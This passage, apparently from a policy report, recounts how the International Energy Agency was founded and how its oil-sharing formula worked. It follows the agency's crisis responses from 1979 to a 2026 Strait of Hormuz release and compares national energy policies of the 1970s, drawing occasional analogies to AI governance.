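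Footnotes in the final communiqué mark France's objections. France rejected the programme of joint action, which included saving energy, sharing oil in emergencies and developing other fuels. It also rejected passages on monetary and trade cooperation, as well as a group of senior officials to carry the work forward. But it accepted the paragraphs on working with exporters and on taking the issue to the United Nations. So France objected mainly to an organized bloc of importers under American leadership, and was willing to discuss oil in a wider setting. The other eight Community members accepted the whole text, although the embargo had divided them only weeks before.

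The officials' group continued its work without France. On 18 November 1974, in Paris, sixteen governments signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which created the International Energy Agency (IEA). Five of them (Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey) had not attended the Washington conference. France and Norway had attended but didn't sign. Norway soon made a special arrangement with limited duties, and France joined in 1992.

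### Stocks, cuts and shares

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (Tractatenblad, 1975) required each member to hold enough oil to maintain normal consumption for 60 days without net imports, based on the previous year's daily average. Members later raised this to 90 days. A country that produced most of its own oil therefore needed a much smaller reserve than one that imported everything. Members could also count spare production capacity or the ability to switch to other fuels towards the total.

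Members had to negotiate which oil counted towards their stocks. Under an annex, they could count oil in refinery tanks, barges and tankers in port, but not oil in pipelines, in petrol stations, on ships at sea or in military stores. They also had to subtract 10% for oil they could not get out of storage, until they agreed on a better figure.

Each government also had to keep a plan ready for reducing consumption. The size of the emergency determined what happened next:

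- If the group as a whole lost at least 7% of its normal consumption, every member had to cut its own consumption by 7%, and the members shared the available oil.
- If the group lost at least 12%, the compulsory cut rose to 10%.
- If one member lost more than 7% while the group as a whole was safe, that member absorbed the first 7% itself. The others made up the rest in proportion to how much oil they consumed.

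The agreement based these percentages on consumption over four recent quarters. A member with more than its required stocks could use the surplus instead of cutting consumption.

The sharing formula starts with what each country may consume after the compulsory cut, its *permissible consumption*. If the group still doesn't have enough oil to meet everyone's permissible consumption, the gap is the *group shortfall*. Members cover the shortfall from their stocks, each in proportion to the size of its required reserve. The rest of a country's permissible consumption is its *supply right*:

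supply right = permissible consumption − (own required reserve ÷ group's required reserve) × group shortfall

The last step is to compare the country's supply right with the oil it has from its own wells and the imports still arriving. A country with less than its supply right may claim the difference from the others, and one with more must give up the excess.

Three imaginary countries together consume 1,000 units of oil a day. Country A produces most of its own oil, while B and C import all of theirs. Exporters cut deliveries by 100 units a day, mainly those to C. The loss is 10% of the group's consumption, so the compulsory cut in consumption is 7%.

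| Units per day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Own production | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Normal net imports | 100 | 300 | 200 | 600 |
| Imports lost | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Oil available | 500 | 270 | 130 | 900 |
| Permissible consumption | 465 | 279 | 186 | 930 |
| Draw from stocks | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Supply right | 460 | 264 | 176 | 900 |
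| Gives up (−) or receives (+) | −40 | −6 | +46 | 0 |

The group is allowed to consume 930 units but has only 900, which leaves a shortfall of 30. A normally accounts for a sixth of the group's imports, so it holds a sixth of the required reserves and draws 5 units from them. B holds half the reserves and draws 15, and C holds a third and draws 10. A and B together give up as much oil as C receives. The amounts always balance because the supply rights add up to the group's permissible consumption minus its shortfall, which is the oil the group has.

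Without sharing, C would have lost 35% of its oil. Under the agreement it consumes 7% less than normal, like the others, and the exporters' choice of target no longer matters. Most of the help comes from A, which lost no imports. A can let 40 of its 100 units of imports go to C instead of shipping oil from its own wells, but it has to use less and draw on its stocks to do so.

The three countries must hold 36,000 units in reserve between them, so at 30 units a day it would take 600 days to use half. If the exporters cut 200 units instead, the compulsory reduction would rise to 10%, the shortfall would be 100 units a day, and half the reserves would be gone in 180 days. The members would then have to decide what further measures to take, including deeper cuts in consumption.

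A different rule applies when only one country loses supply. Suppose C loses 30 units and nobody else loses any. The group loses only 3%, too little for general sharing, but C loses 15% of its consumption. It absorbs 14 units and may claim the other 16, 10 from A and 6 from B. If this rule had been in force in 1973, the Netherlands would have had a legal claim to oil from its neighbours.

The agreement shared out oil among members but did not set its price. A country that received oil paid the price of similar commercial sales, so membership did not protect it from high prices.

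### How sharing would start

In 1973 governments had to choose openly whether to help a country under embargo. The agreement made help the default, so a government afraid of angering exporters could say it had no choice. The agency's secretariat, its permanent staff, would determine whether a loss had reached one of the thresholds. Officials from the member countries then had two days to meet and two more to report. Ministers or their delegates, sitting as the Governing Board, had another two days to meet and two to decide. The emergency measures took effect automatically unless the Board voted to stop or change them, and members had 15 days to carry them out. The measures would be in full operation at most about 23 days after the secretariat's finding.

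The voting rules made it hard to block decisions. Each country had three basic votes, and the members divided another 100 according to oil consumption. The United States had 51 of the 148 votes, Japan 18 and West Germany 11. An ordinary decision needed 60% of all the votes and the support of at least half the countries voting. The United States couldn't block a decision alone, but it could with the help of Japan, West Germany, Britain or Italy.

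Opponents needed 60% of the votes and at least 12 of the 16 countries to stop general oil sharing. They needed 14 countries, whatever their size, to stop help for a single country short of oil. That country and any two supporters could therefore keep the help going even if the United States wanted to stop it. New obligations not already in the agreement required unanimity.

Oil companies were to do most of the practical work. Governments had to collect data from the companies in their territory, such as production, stocks, costs, prices and access to crude oil, and pass it to the secretariat, which would keep it confidential. The secretariat had to consult companies before declaring an emergency, and an industry board would advise it while sharing was under way. This gave governments information they had lacked in 1973 and let them keep using the companies' tankers and expertise. The arrangement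 was awkward for the United States, because American competition law required the Justice Department to clear meetings involving US companies unless the companies were willing to attend at their own risk, as Keohane notes in *The international energy agency* (1978).

Members began applying the agreement the day they signed it, as far as their laws allowed, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. After three years, any member could leave with a year's notice. The agreement set no penalty for refusing to share oil, although penalties were the only design feature Poirier and Hoffman linked to better results in most kinds of treaty. The main reason to comply was that a country that refused to help others could hardly expect their help later.

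### Why a club, and why an American one?

The International Energy Agency was a *consumer club*, a group of importing countries that share burdens and benefits among members and exclude others. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) offers the best-known explanation of how such arrangements arise. It distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each government helps the others simply by pursuing its own interests. Cooperation is necessary when governments' policies would otherwise conflict, and it requires them to adjust those policies to one another. On this view, the quarrels of 1973 were the reason importers needed an agreement, not evidence that they were unable to cooperate.

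Keohane thinks a dominant state often plays an important and sometimes crucial part in creating a regime. The United States was less dominant than it had been in the 1950s, and Europeans no longer felt as strong a need to defer to it in return for military protection. This helps explain why France could refuse to join the International Energy Agency. But the United States still used a third of the world's energy and produced most of its own oil, so it could offer other members a claim on oil that would otherwise have gone to Americans. For his 1978 article, Keohane interviewed ten agency officials and studied the board's records. He found that the United States had the most influence on major decisions and that a core group of the Americans, the West Germans and the secretariat dominated the agency's politics.

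Leadership is only part of Keohane's explanation. He also argues that a regime is easier to maintain than to create, and that it can affect how willing even self-interested governments are to cooperate. For oil, information is probably a large part of the reason. Ignorance of how much oil was missing and who had it worsened the panic of 1973. A government that knows its neighbours' stocks has less reason to outbid them, and once a secretariat is collecting the figures every month, keeping it going takes much less effort than negotiating a new arrangement during a crisis.

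The small membership helped too. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, argue that energy cooperation is easier to manage in small groups of relevant countries, with commitments that fit each country's interests as far as possible. A club also limits free riding, because only members have a right to shared oil. But non-members such as France would still benefit as much as members if the members' restraint calmed the market or lowered prices.

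Leadership may be the hardest part of this precedent to reproduce for AI. The United States proposed the oil importers' group and accepted obligations that could require it to give up oil even when nobody had cut off its own supplies. But the current US government opposes formal structures for governing AI worldwide.

### Whose interests did it serve?

Critics see the agency mainly as an instrument of American power. Bromley (1991), in *American Hegemony and World Oil*, argues that the United States never lost its dominance and continued to control the world oil industry. If he is right, we can learn little from the agency about cooperation without a dominant state, because there still was one. Gottlieb, in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that the older Western oil regime collapsed once the United States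 had lost relative power in oil, and that Western attempts to rebuild one strong enough to counter OPEC failed. Both disagree with Keohane about how much an institution can do apart from the power behind it.

The text of the agreement only partly supports the critics, because its voting rules favoured the United States but its sharing rules could work against American wishes. The agency also does not appear to have been part of a master plan. Auffant finds that the United States had no coherent strategy during the crisis and regained its leadership by improvising, largely through its partnership with Saudi Arabia. Any judgement of how much the agency's formal powers mattered has to account for the next emergency, in 1979, when it relied on informal bargaining instead.

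The complaint about poor importers is harder to answer. Simon estimated that at $8.50 a barrel, oil would cost developing countries an extra $9 billion in 1974 and push their combined current account deficit to about $22 billion. He expected India, Bangladesh and the drought-stricken parts of West Africa to be among the worst hit, because they had little means of paying for the imports they needed. The ministers in Washington expressed particular concern about these countries and promised to try to maintain aid.

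But the agreement did not entitle developing countries to any oil. Its members promised only to give "full consideration" to those countries' needs, and said they did not aim to increase their own share of world supplies in an emergency. The agreement could even make matters worse for outsiders at first, because its members had to buy oil to fill their reserves. Simon thought companies and governments would want to add about 200 million barrels to their stocks in 1974, in the same market where India and Bangladesh had to buy.

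The founders opened the agreement only to members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body made up mostly of rich countries. There was a practical case for a small membership, because a country that couldn't afford its current imports could hardly store two months' worth, and sharing works only if members have something to contribute. But the OECD rule did not fully follow this reasoning. Simon had named Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey as developing countries better able than most to finance more expensive oil. Turkey belonged to the OECD and became a founding member of the agency, but the other three could not have joined even if they had held the required stocks.

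## Did the oil-sharing system work when supplies failed again?

The IEA has never used its 1974 sharing formula, despite several supply crises since then. Its members gradually turned to a simpler method, in which countries sell part of their emergency stocks at the same time. They changed methods largely because of what happened in 1979.

### A small shortage and a large price rise

Unrest in Iran disrupted its oil industry during 1978, and exports virtually stopped in December. A 2005 IEA factsheet puts the gross loss at about 5.6 million barrels a day for six months. Saudi Arabia and other countries made up much of it by pumping more. In March 1979 the agency's Governing Board warned that supplies could still fall 2 million barrels a day short of demand, about 5% of members' consumption, according to the IEA's 1994 official history.

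By that autumn the price of oil had doubled. Between December 1978 and December 1980 it rose by 160%, from $12 or $13 a barrel to between $30 and $37, according to *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981), an audit by the US Congress's General Accounting Office.

In a history of the period, Clark finds it hard to understand why such a modest shortfall had such a large effect. Panicked buyers, especially in Europe and Japan, outbid one another on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes for prompt delivery. Stocks were low, and people who feared a worse shortage wanted extra oil to store.

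Countries outside the communist bloc used about 52 million barrels of oil a day in 1978. If companies and their customers had tried to add ten days' consumption to their tanks over six months, they would have needed roughly 2.9 million extra barrels a day. Each buyer might have had a good reason to stock up, but together they would have more than doubled the shortage that worried them.

The market had also changed since 1973, when the big oil companies spread the shortage among their customers. That year, 75% of internationally traded crude went to those companies under long-term contracts. By 1979 the share had fallen to 42%, so the companies had less oil to reroute and more buyers had to find their own.

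The 1974 agreement was little help in 1979 because its 7% threshold measured lost oil, not price. The founders had prepared for another embargo, in which some countries might run short of oil, but most of the damage came from higher prices for everyone. Proposals to regulate AI projects above a set amount of computing power carry a similar risk, because computing power may not measure what causes the harm.

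In May 1979 Sweden reported a shortfall of more than 7% and asked the Board to start sharing oil for a single member. It was the only formal request of this kind in the agency's first 20 years. The Board found too little support and passed the case to the secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower Soviet deliveries, technical problems and price controls. Several oil companies said they were willing to help, and the shortage eased.

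Under the rules, help for a single member could be stopped only if 14 countries voted against sharing. That rule was never used, apparently because the secretariat had not first made the formal finding needed to start the process. GAO concluded that the agency's data were too unreliable to show with confidence whether a 7% shortage existed. Governments therefore still had some discretion over whether to start a procedure that was meant to be automatic.

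The Board's main response to the crisis was a pledge in March 1979 to cut demand by 2 million barrels a day. The pledge wasn't legally binding, and it set a target for the whole group without dividing it among countries. A government could free ride on the savings of others, and nobody could show that it had broken a promise.

According to GAO, the United States and a few other members did better, but the rest had cut their expected consumption by an average of only 2.6% by the end of the year. The State Department objected that savings across the group had reached about 3.5% by the last quarter, but one of its senior officials said in 1981 that the decision "was not effective". The United States had also subsidized heating oil imports in 1979, despite its commitment to import less. Some members and oil companies signed private deals with exporters at spot-market prices, much as importers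 had done after the embargo.

### The Iran-Iraq war

In September 1980 war broke out between Iraq and Iran, and the market lost about 3 million barrels a day from Iraq and 1 million from Iran. The Board met on 1 October and asked members to urge companies to draw on their stocks and avoid unusual purchases on the spot market.

Spot prices still climbed to around $40 a barrel by December. Ministers then agreed that members could let their stocks fall below the required 90 days of imports. The agency's executive director would identify countries that were short of oil and look for others that could help them. GAO called this an informal sharing system, though the State and Energy Departments disputed that description. By January 1981 the worst of the supply disruption was over, even though the war went on.

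It's hard to tell how much of this was the agency's doing. GAO gave it some credit, but also pointed to high stocks, a 7.5% fall in oil consumption during 1980, extra production by other exporters and a partial recovery of Iraqi and Iranian exports. In a 1982 study quoted in the IEA's history, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave thought the industry would probably have drawn down its stocks anyway, because business was slack and high interest rates made oil expensive to store. But they also thought governments had done much to end the crisis by not bidding against one another and by signalling that companies could use their compulsory stocks.

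Companies entered the 1979 crisis with low oil stocks and the 1980 crisis with high ones, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of cooperation. The comparison does suggest that high stocks can prevent much of the panic that the sharing formula was supposed to deal with.

### From sharing oil to releasing stocks

After these two crises, members accepted that a supply loss well below 7% could do serious economic damage. In December 1981 they agreed that the Board must meet promptly in any significant disruption and listed the measures it should consider. In July 1984 they adopted the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures, a procedure for deciding together how much oil each country would release from stocks or save.

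Sharing would have started automatically, but a stock release needs a political decision, so hesitation could delay it. In exchange, members gained flexibility, since they could respond to a small loss and each could contribute in the way that suited it. They kept the sharing system in reserve for the worst emergencies.

Releasing stocks is also easier for governments than sharing oil, because none has to give up oil to another member at a price the two could dispute. The agency set up an arbitration centre for such disputes in 1980, but the centre had heard no cases by 1994. In a stock release, each government puts more oil on the market, and because oil trades worldwide, this eases prices everywhere, including in countries that contributed nothing. The secretariat also pointed out in 1984 that governments pay for stocks before a crisis, so using them does not add to the economic damage.

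Nobody knows whether the sharing system would have worked. After a trial run in 1980, GAO doubted that it would, citing data errors, a misleading count of emergency reserves and the lack of a way for governments to settle price disputes. The US Energy and Justice Departments thought the same trial clearly showed that the system was workable.

The first coordinated release came in January 1991, after a long delay. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but in early October the agency still declined to recommend using stocks. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) accused it of dawdling, called the 7% threshold arbitrary and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share. The Board adopted the release plan on 11 January 1991, days before the US-led attack on Iraqi forces. Unlike the 1979 pledge, the plan was binding and set an amount for each country.

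According to the IEA's summary of its history, the next release came in 2005, after hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged oil installations in the Gulf of Mexico. This time the disruption began in the agency's largest member rather than in an exporting country.

By 2011 members were willing to act on a much smaller loss. Upheaval in Libya had kept an estimated 132 million barrels off the market, or less than 1 million barrels a day when spread over six months (Clayton, 2012). But oil prices had risen by more than 20%, and governments feared for a fragile economic recovery. Twelve members released about 60 million barrels between July and September. The price rise was a main reason for acting, although a much larger one in 1979 had not been enough to start the agency's emergency system.

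Members released stocks twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, 182.7 million barrels in all. That was a record until 2026.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Iran attacked commercial ships and effectively stopped cargo traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through it. *The IEA is releasing a record 400 million barrels of emergency oil* (Petrequin and Grieshaber, 2026) reports that by 11 March exports of crude oil and refined products were below 10% of their pre-war level.

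That day all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). They decided less than two weeks after the war began, compared with more than five months after the invasion of Kuwait. They could do so because governments already held over 1.2 billion barrels and required companies to hold another 600 million. Members had started building these stocks decades earlier, and an agreement to start in March 2026 would have come too late to help.

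When members confirmed their plans, their contributions came to 426 million barrels. The table adds up the IEA (2026) list of contributions by region.

| Region | Million barrels | Largest contributors | Expected to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 199.7 | United States 172.2, Canada 23.6 | End of March |
| Europe | 117.8 | Germany 19.5, France 14.6 | End of March |
| Asia and Oceania | 108.7 | Japan 79.8, South Korea 22.5 | Immediately |

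The United States supplied 40% of the total. About 28 million barrels came from extra production in Canada and Mexico, so the stock release was close to 400 million. In a separate update, the IEA (2026) called the war the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. It described the release as a "buffer" and said that getting ships moving through the strait again was most important.

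The figures support that caution. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait before the war, so 400 million barrels equals about 20 days of normal traffic. Members couldn't release the oil that fast, and by 15 October they had released about 330 million barrels, or around 1.5 million a day. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The release therefore replaced a little under a fifth of the missing oil.

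Lower consumption made up much more of the difference. World demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. Some of the adjustment took place outside the agency. China, the world's largest crude oil importer and not a member, sharply cut its imports and refinery output (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*).

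Oil prices rose and fell with the war and the diplomacy. They fell sharply on 15 June, when US and Iranian officials agreed to end hostilities and reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Swagath, 2026, *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*). But by 13 July the conflict was escalating again, and Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose by more than 4% (Gnana, 2026, *Oil jumps amid fears of prolonged disruption in Strait of Hormuz*). At the end of July, Brent cost about $85 a barrel and US forces were blockading Iran (Holloway, 2026, *Strait of Hormuz Oil Crisis Drives Brent Toward Weekly Gain of 12%*).

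Shipping partly recovered despite the fighting. By September, 10.9 million barrels a day were passing through the strait, about half the pre-war amount. Exports of refined products recovered less. The Middle East shipped 1.9 million barrels a day of them in September, down from 4.7 million before the war, according to Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*. The shortfall contributed to a worldwide diesel shortage. Crude oil made up about 70% of the planned release, and it can't relieve that shortage until it is refined.

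The shortage also brought back some of the rivalry of 1973. President Donald Trump warned that he might ban US diesel exports unless other countries in the G7, a group of large rich democracies, put more diesel on the market. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude oil and diesel. Five days later the IEA said that finishing its earlier releases quickly could supply about 100 million barrels. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that analysts and some governments doubted that all of the 100 million barrels would be new oil. Their doubts were reasonable, because members had pledged 426 million barrels in the spring and released about 330 million, so about 96 million barrels from that pledge were still to come.

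In November the IEA forecast that supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of the year. The bank JPMorgan had forecast a surplus of 1.4 million for October. Some tankers were now crossing the strait with their tracking signals off to avoid attack. Members still had 71 million barrels to release by the end of February, including 15 million of diesel, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

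But shipping was still in danger. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that five tankers had struck mines in the strait on 30 November and 1 December. Although Gulf exports in November had been above 80% of their pre-war level, Brent closed at $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

### What would prices have been without the release?

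Nobody can observe what oil would have cost in 2026 if members had kept their stocks. Comparing prices before and after 11 March doesn't isolate the effect of the release, because news of the war was also moving prices. Traders may also have already expected a release, since G7 energy ministers had backed the idea the day before.

Without the release, the world would have had to manage on about 1.5% less oil. If a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by 1%, prices would have had to be about 15% higher to bring consumption down to the smaller supply. If the same rise reduces consumption by only 0.5%, prices would have had to be about 30% higher. Both assumptions are illustrations, so these figures give only a rough idea of the release's possible effect.

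The calculation also leaves out how companies react to public stocks. A company that expects the government to release oil in a crisis may store less of its own, and buyers may store some of the released oil instead of using it. Both would make the release less effective. But the release may have prevented a rush to hoard oil like the one in 1979, which would make its effect larger than calculated. The secretariat claimed in 1984 that releases calm buyers in this way, though the events of 2026 don't provide a clear test. The release probably kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been, but by an unknown amount.

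A reserve is best suited to a disruption that ends before the stocks run low. In October 2026, members still held roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*. Even if members could have used every barrel, these stocks would have replaced a loss of 8 million barrels a day for about four and a half months. Observed global oil stocks were already 509 million barrels below their pre-war level at the end of September, which left less protection against another shock. They began to rise again in October, mainly because more oil was leaving the Gulf.

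Exporters may now build their own reserves outside the Gulf. Amrita Sen, founder of the consultancy Energy Aspects, expects the state oil companies of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi to store oil closer to their main customers, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). That oil would already be past the Strait of Hormuz if Iran closed it again.

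## Which national responses to the energy crisis lasted?

The IEA could release so much oil in 2026 because its members had spent decades storing it. Governments also responded to the oil shocks at home by capping prices, setting fuel standards for cars, building reactors, subsidizing wind turbines and trying to make oil from coal. Some of these policies look very different after fifty years than they did after ten.

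| Policy | Aim | Main cost | After about ten years | By the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil price controls, 1971–1981 | Hold down inflation | Queues and waste | Gone | Gone |
| Project Independence, 1973 | End US reliance on foreign energy | Spread over many programmes | Imports still over a quarter of oil use | US a net energy exporter, thanks to shale |
| US petroleum reserve, 1975 | Cover lost imports | Buying and storing oil | Nearly 500 million barrels | Largest contributor to the 2026 release |
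| US fuel-economy standards, 1975 | Double the mileage of new cars | New designs, paid for by carmakers and buyers | Goal nearly met | Standards remain, but without fines |
| US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980 | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | $88 billion planned, little of it spent | Gone | Gone |
| France's Messmer plan, 1974 | Replace oil in power stations | Over €80 billion for reactors (2010 prices) | Nuclear supplies about 65% of electricity | About the same share |
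| Danish wind subsidies, 1979 | Develop a home-grown energy source | At first 30% of a turbine's price | Wind supplies about 2% of electricity | More than half |
| Japan's energy-saving law, 1979 | Use less energy in industry and buildings | Investment by firms | Energy use per unit of output down about a third since 1973 | Law still in force, with wider scope |

### How price controls produced queues

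Petrol shortages in the United States began months before the embargo that Americans often blame for the queues of the 1970s. On 15 August 1971 President Nixon froze wages, prices and rents for 90 days to fight inflation, and controls on oil products outlasted the freeze. World oil prices were rising, and a company that bought foreign oil at the world price and sold petrol at the controlled price lost money, as Manville (2020) explains in *Roads, Prices, and Shortages*. In 1973 the government asked oil companies to give every dealer the same share of supplies as in 1971–72, but the scheme was voluntary and many companies supplied their own stations first. By June, four months before the embargo, more than 1,500 stations had closed at least temporarily and another 400 had shut for good.

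Stations could pass on some of their higher costs, but limits on their profits kept prices too low to clear the queues. The researchers Frech and Lee, cited in National Review's *Forgetting the 1970s Gas Lines, at Our Peril* (2022), estimated that time spent queuing added the equivalent of more than 50% to the pump price in 1974 and about 33% in 1979. Petrol averaged 53 cents a gallon in 1974, so the wait was equivalent to at least another 26 cents a gallon. Nobody received the hours that drivers lost, whereas if stations had charged the extra 26 cents, the government could have taxed some of it and compensated poorer drivers.

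Deacon's *An Economic Analysis of Gasoline Price Controls* describes separate controls on crude oil, with several price tiers. A well's output up to a set level was "old" oil, which by the late 1970s had to sell for about $6 a barrel. Output above that level was "new" oil and could sell for more. This gave refiners with plenty of old oil a large advantage, which the government tried to remove by making them pay refiners who had less.

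These payments encouraged imports. Suppose that imported oil costs $14, old oil costs $6 and old oil makes up 40% of the crude that refiners use. A refiner who imports one more barrel gains the right to 0.4 barrels of old oil at $8 below the import price, which is worth $3.20. The import now costs the refiner only $10.80, though the country still pays $14 for it. The government was subsidizing foreign oil while promising to end the need for it. Econlib, a free-market economics site, points out that there were no queues for most of the decade. The subsidy helps explain this, because imports usually filled the gap.

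National responses to the energy crisis did not hold up in 1979. In *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979*, Verleger (1979) found that American refiners imported about 10% more crude between April and June than a year earlier but delivered less fuel to customers, putting the difference into storage. Verleger estimated the shortage at about 900,000 barrels a day and calculated that it would have been only 323,000 if companies had managed their stocks as they had in 1978.

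A pricing rule was part of the reason. Refiners could raise petrol prices each month to reflect the previous month's increase in crude costs, including on petrol already in storage. Holding petrol back was profitable if crude costs rose by more than about 0.5 to 0.7 cents a gallon each month, and they rose by 2 cents in April and almost 4 in June. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy was urging refiners to build stocks and ordered large refiners to sell crude to small ones, many of which could make little or no petrol from it.

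Economists who discussed Verleger's paper mostly agreed that the allocation rules had made the shortage worse, but several doubted that the department had caused the stockbuilding. Robert Lawrence pointed out that stocks were low and people expected prices to rise, so companies would have hoarded anyway. Arthur Okun thought it prudent to build stocks when nobody knew what Iran would export that winter. Christopher Sims blamed the plan to lift price controls in stages, because it gave companies a reason to wait. The rules probably made a manageable shortage worse, though by how much is uncertain.

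### Independence, cars and the reserve

In November 1973 Nixon announced Project Independence, which called for the United States to meet its energy needs "without relying on any foreign nation" by 1980. But by 1977 imports had risen to nearly half of American oil consumption, according to Econlib's *The failure of America’s ‘Twin Track’ Energy Policy in the 1970s*. New oil from Alaska did little more than offset falling production elsewhere.

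The United States became a net energy exporter only decades later, with the shale boom, and exporting protected it less than Nixon had hoped. *Lessons from the 1970s Energy Crisis Can Help Prevent the Next One* (O'Sullivan and Bordoff, 2023) calls energy independence a chimera and favours open, connected world markets. The events of 2026 support the first point, since an exporting country still pays world prices, and by the autumn President Trump was threatening to ban diesel exports.

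The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 had more lasting effects. It created the petroleum reserve and required carmakers to raise the average mileage of their new cars to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 level. But the same law kept price controls on crude oil, which gave drivers little reason to want the economical cars that manufacturers had to build. Verleger's figures show that petrol rose from 39 cents a gallon in 1973 to 64 cents in 1978, or 65%, while consumer prices rose by about 47%. After inflation, the price of petrol had risen only 12%. Verleger's model implies that a rise of that size would eventually cut consumption by only about 2%.

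### Oil from coal

The second oil shock led to a much more ambitious plan. In 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation to replace 2.5 million barrels of oil a day by 1990, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Most of the replacement would be synthetic fuel, meaning liquid or gas made from coal, shale or tar sands.

The House of Representatives had approved a $3 billion scheme with a narrower purpose. Companies were afraid to build expensive plants because OPEC could ruin them by cutting the price of crude. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* explains that the government would promise to buy their fuel or guarantee its price, and would pay only if OPEC made such a cut. With an election approaching, the Senate turned this into an $88 billion programme. Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels*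 reports that the final law, signed in June 1980, set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress knew that the new Synthetic Fuels Corporation would need time to start, so it also set up a separate "fast start" programme under a defence law, according to *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980).

In Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels*, the energy economist Hans Landsberg argued that Congress should have paid for learning how to make the fuel instead of demanding a fixed amount by a fixed date. Nobody had ever built a plant that produced 50,000 barrels a day, and each one would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The 1987 target required ten of them, which would have used about 70 million tons of coal a year. The 1992 target required forty, which would have cost at least $140 billion at those prices. The corporation's managers, who saw themselves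 as investment bankers, made matters worse by choosing projects for their creditworthiness.

Oil prices began to weaken in mid-1982, and most companies withdrew. Congress kept the production target until late 1984. The corporation had put about $1 billion into projects by 1986, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a group that opposes energy subsidies. One project, a California plant that turned coal into gas for generating electricity, worked well. The largest, the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, also produced gas from coal, but its private owners abandoned it in 1985, leaving the Department of Energy responsible for a $1.5 billion loan it had guaranteed. An electricity cooperative later took over the plant, which continued producing gas for decades.

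The slow start probably saved money. Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* suggests that if the corporation had built several big plants quickly, the government might have had to keep paying for fuel that nobody wanted at that price. But Landsberg did not want Congress to abandon the technology. He expected oil to become expensive again and thought a programme with realistic goals could use the lessons of the failed one.

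### Reactors, turbines and factories

France moved faster than the United States and on a larger scale. In March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to order 13 large reactors within two years. Nuclear power then supplied about 8% of French electricity and oil around 40%. By 1985 the nuclear share was about 65%. France repeatedly built an American reactor design that already worked, so it avoided having to scale up an untested process.

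France's nuclear plan rested on bad forecasts. Officials had imagined 170 reactors by 2000, but electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected, and France stopped at 58. Cars and lorries continued to run on oil. Relying on a few standard designs also carried a risk that became clear in 2022, when corrosion in the pipes of several reactors helped push nuclear output to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

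Denmark got about 90% of its energy from oil in 1973, nearly all of it imported. Its quickest remedy was to burn coal instead of oil in power stations, and wind played a minor role. From 1979 the state paid 30% of the price of an approved turbine, and small firms improved their machines by selling them to farmers and local cooperatives. Wind still supplied only about 2% of Danish electricity in 1990, and a reviewer could reasonably have called the policy a disappointment then. Wind's share passed half about thirty years later, after several more rounds of support. The early subsidies were only partly responsible for that growth, but they helped create an industry that later governments could build on.

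Japan depended on oil for about three-quarters of its energy. Its 1979 law made large factories appoint energy managers and set standards for buildings and appliances. Energy use per unit of economic output fell by about a third between 1973 and the mid-1980s. Some of that saving came from moving production abroad, as Japan closed nearly all its aluminium smelters, which use huge amounts of electricity, and imported the metal from countries with cheaper power.

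### Why the same shock led to different choices

Inflation-adjusted oil prices rose by more than 500% in seven years for every importing country. In *The irony of state strength* (1986), the political scientist John Ikenberry compared how the United States, France, West Germany and Japan responded. He looked for the explanation in the tools each state already had, such as publicly owned companies, control over credit and the way its agencies were organized.

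The French state owned the national electricity company and could direct loans to it, so it could easily launch a huge building programme. Japan's government also influenced lending, but Ikenberry notes that its private banks were larger and that officials had to negotiate more. The US government had no national electricity or oil company, but it did have price controls, which it had adopted for another purpose two years before the embargo.

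Intervening more can leave a government weaker. Ikenberry cites a British civil servant's remark that as governments intervene more, their responsibilities grow faster than their power to meet them. The American controls are an example. According to Manville, officials had to amend them hundreds of times in eight years, often to repair the effects of earlier rules.

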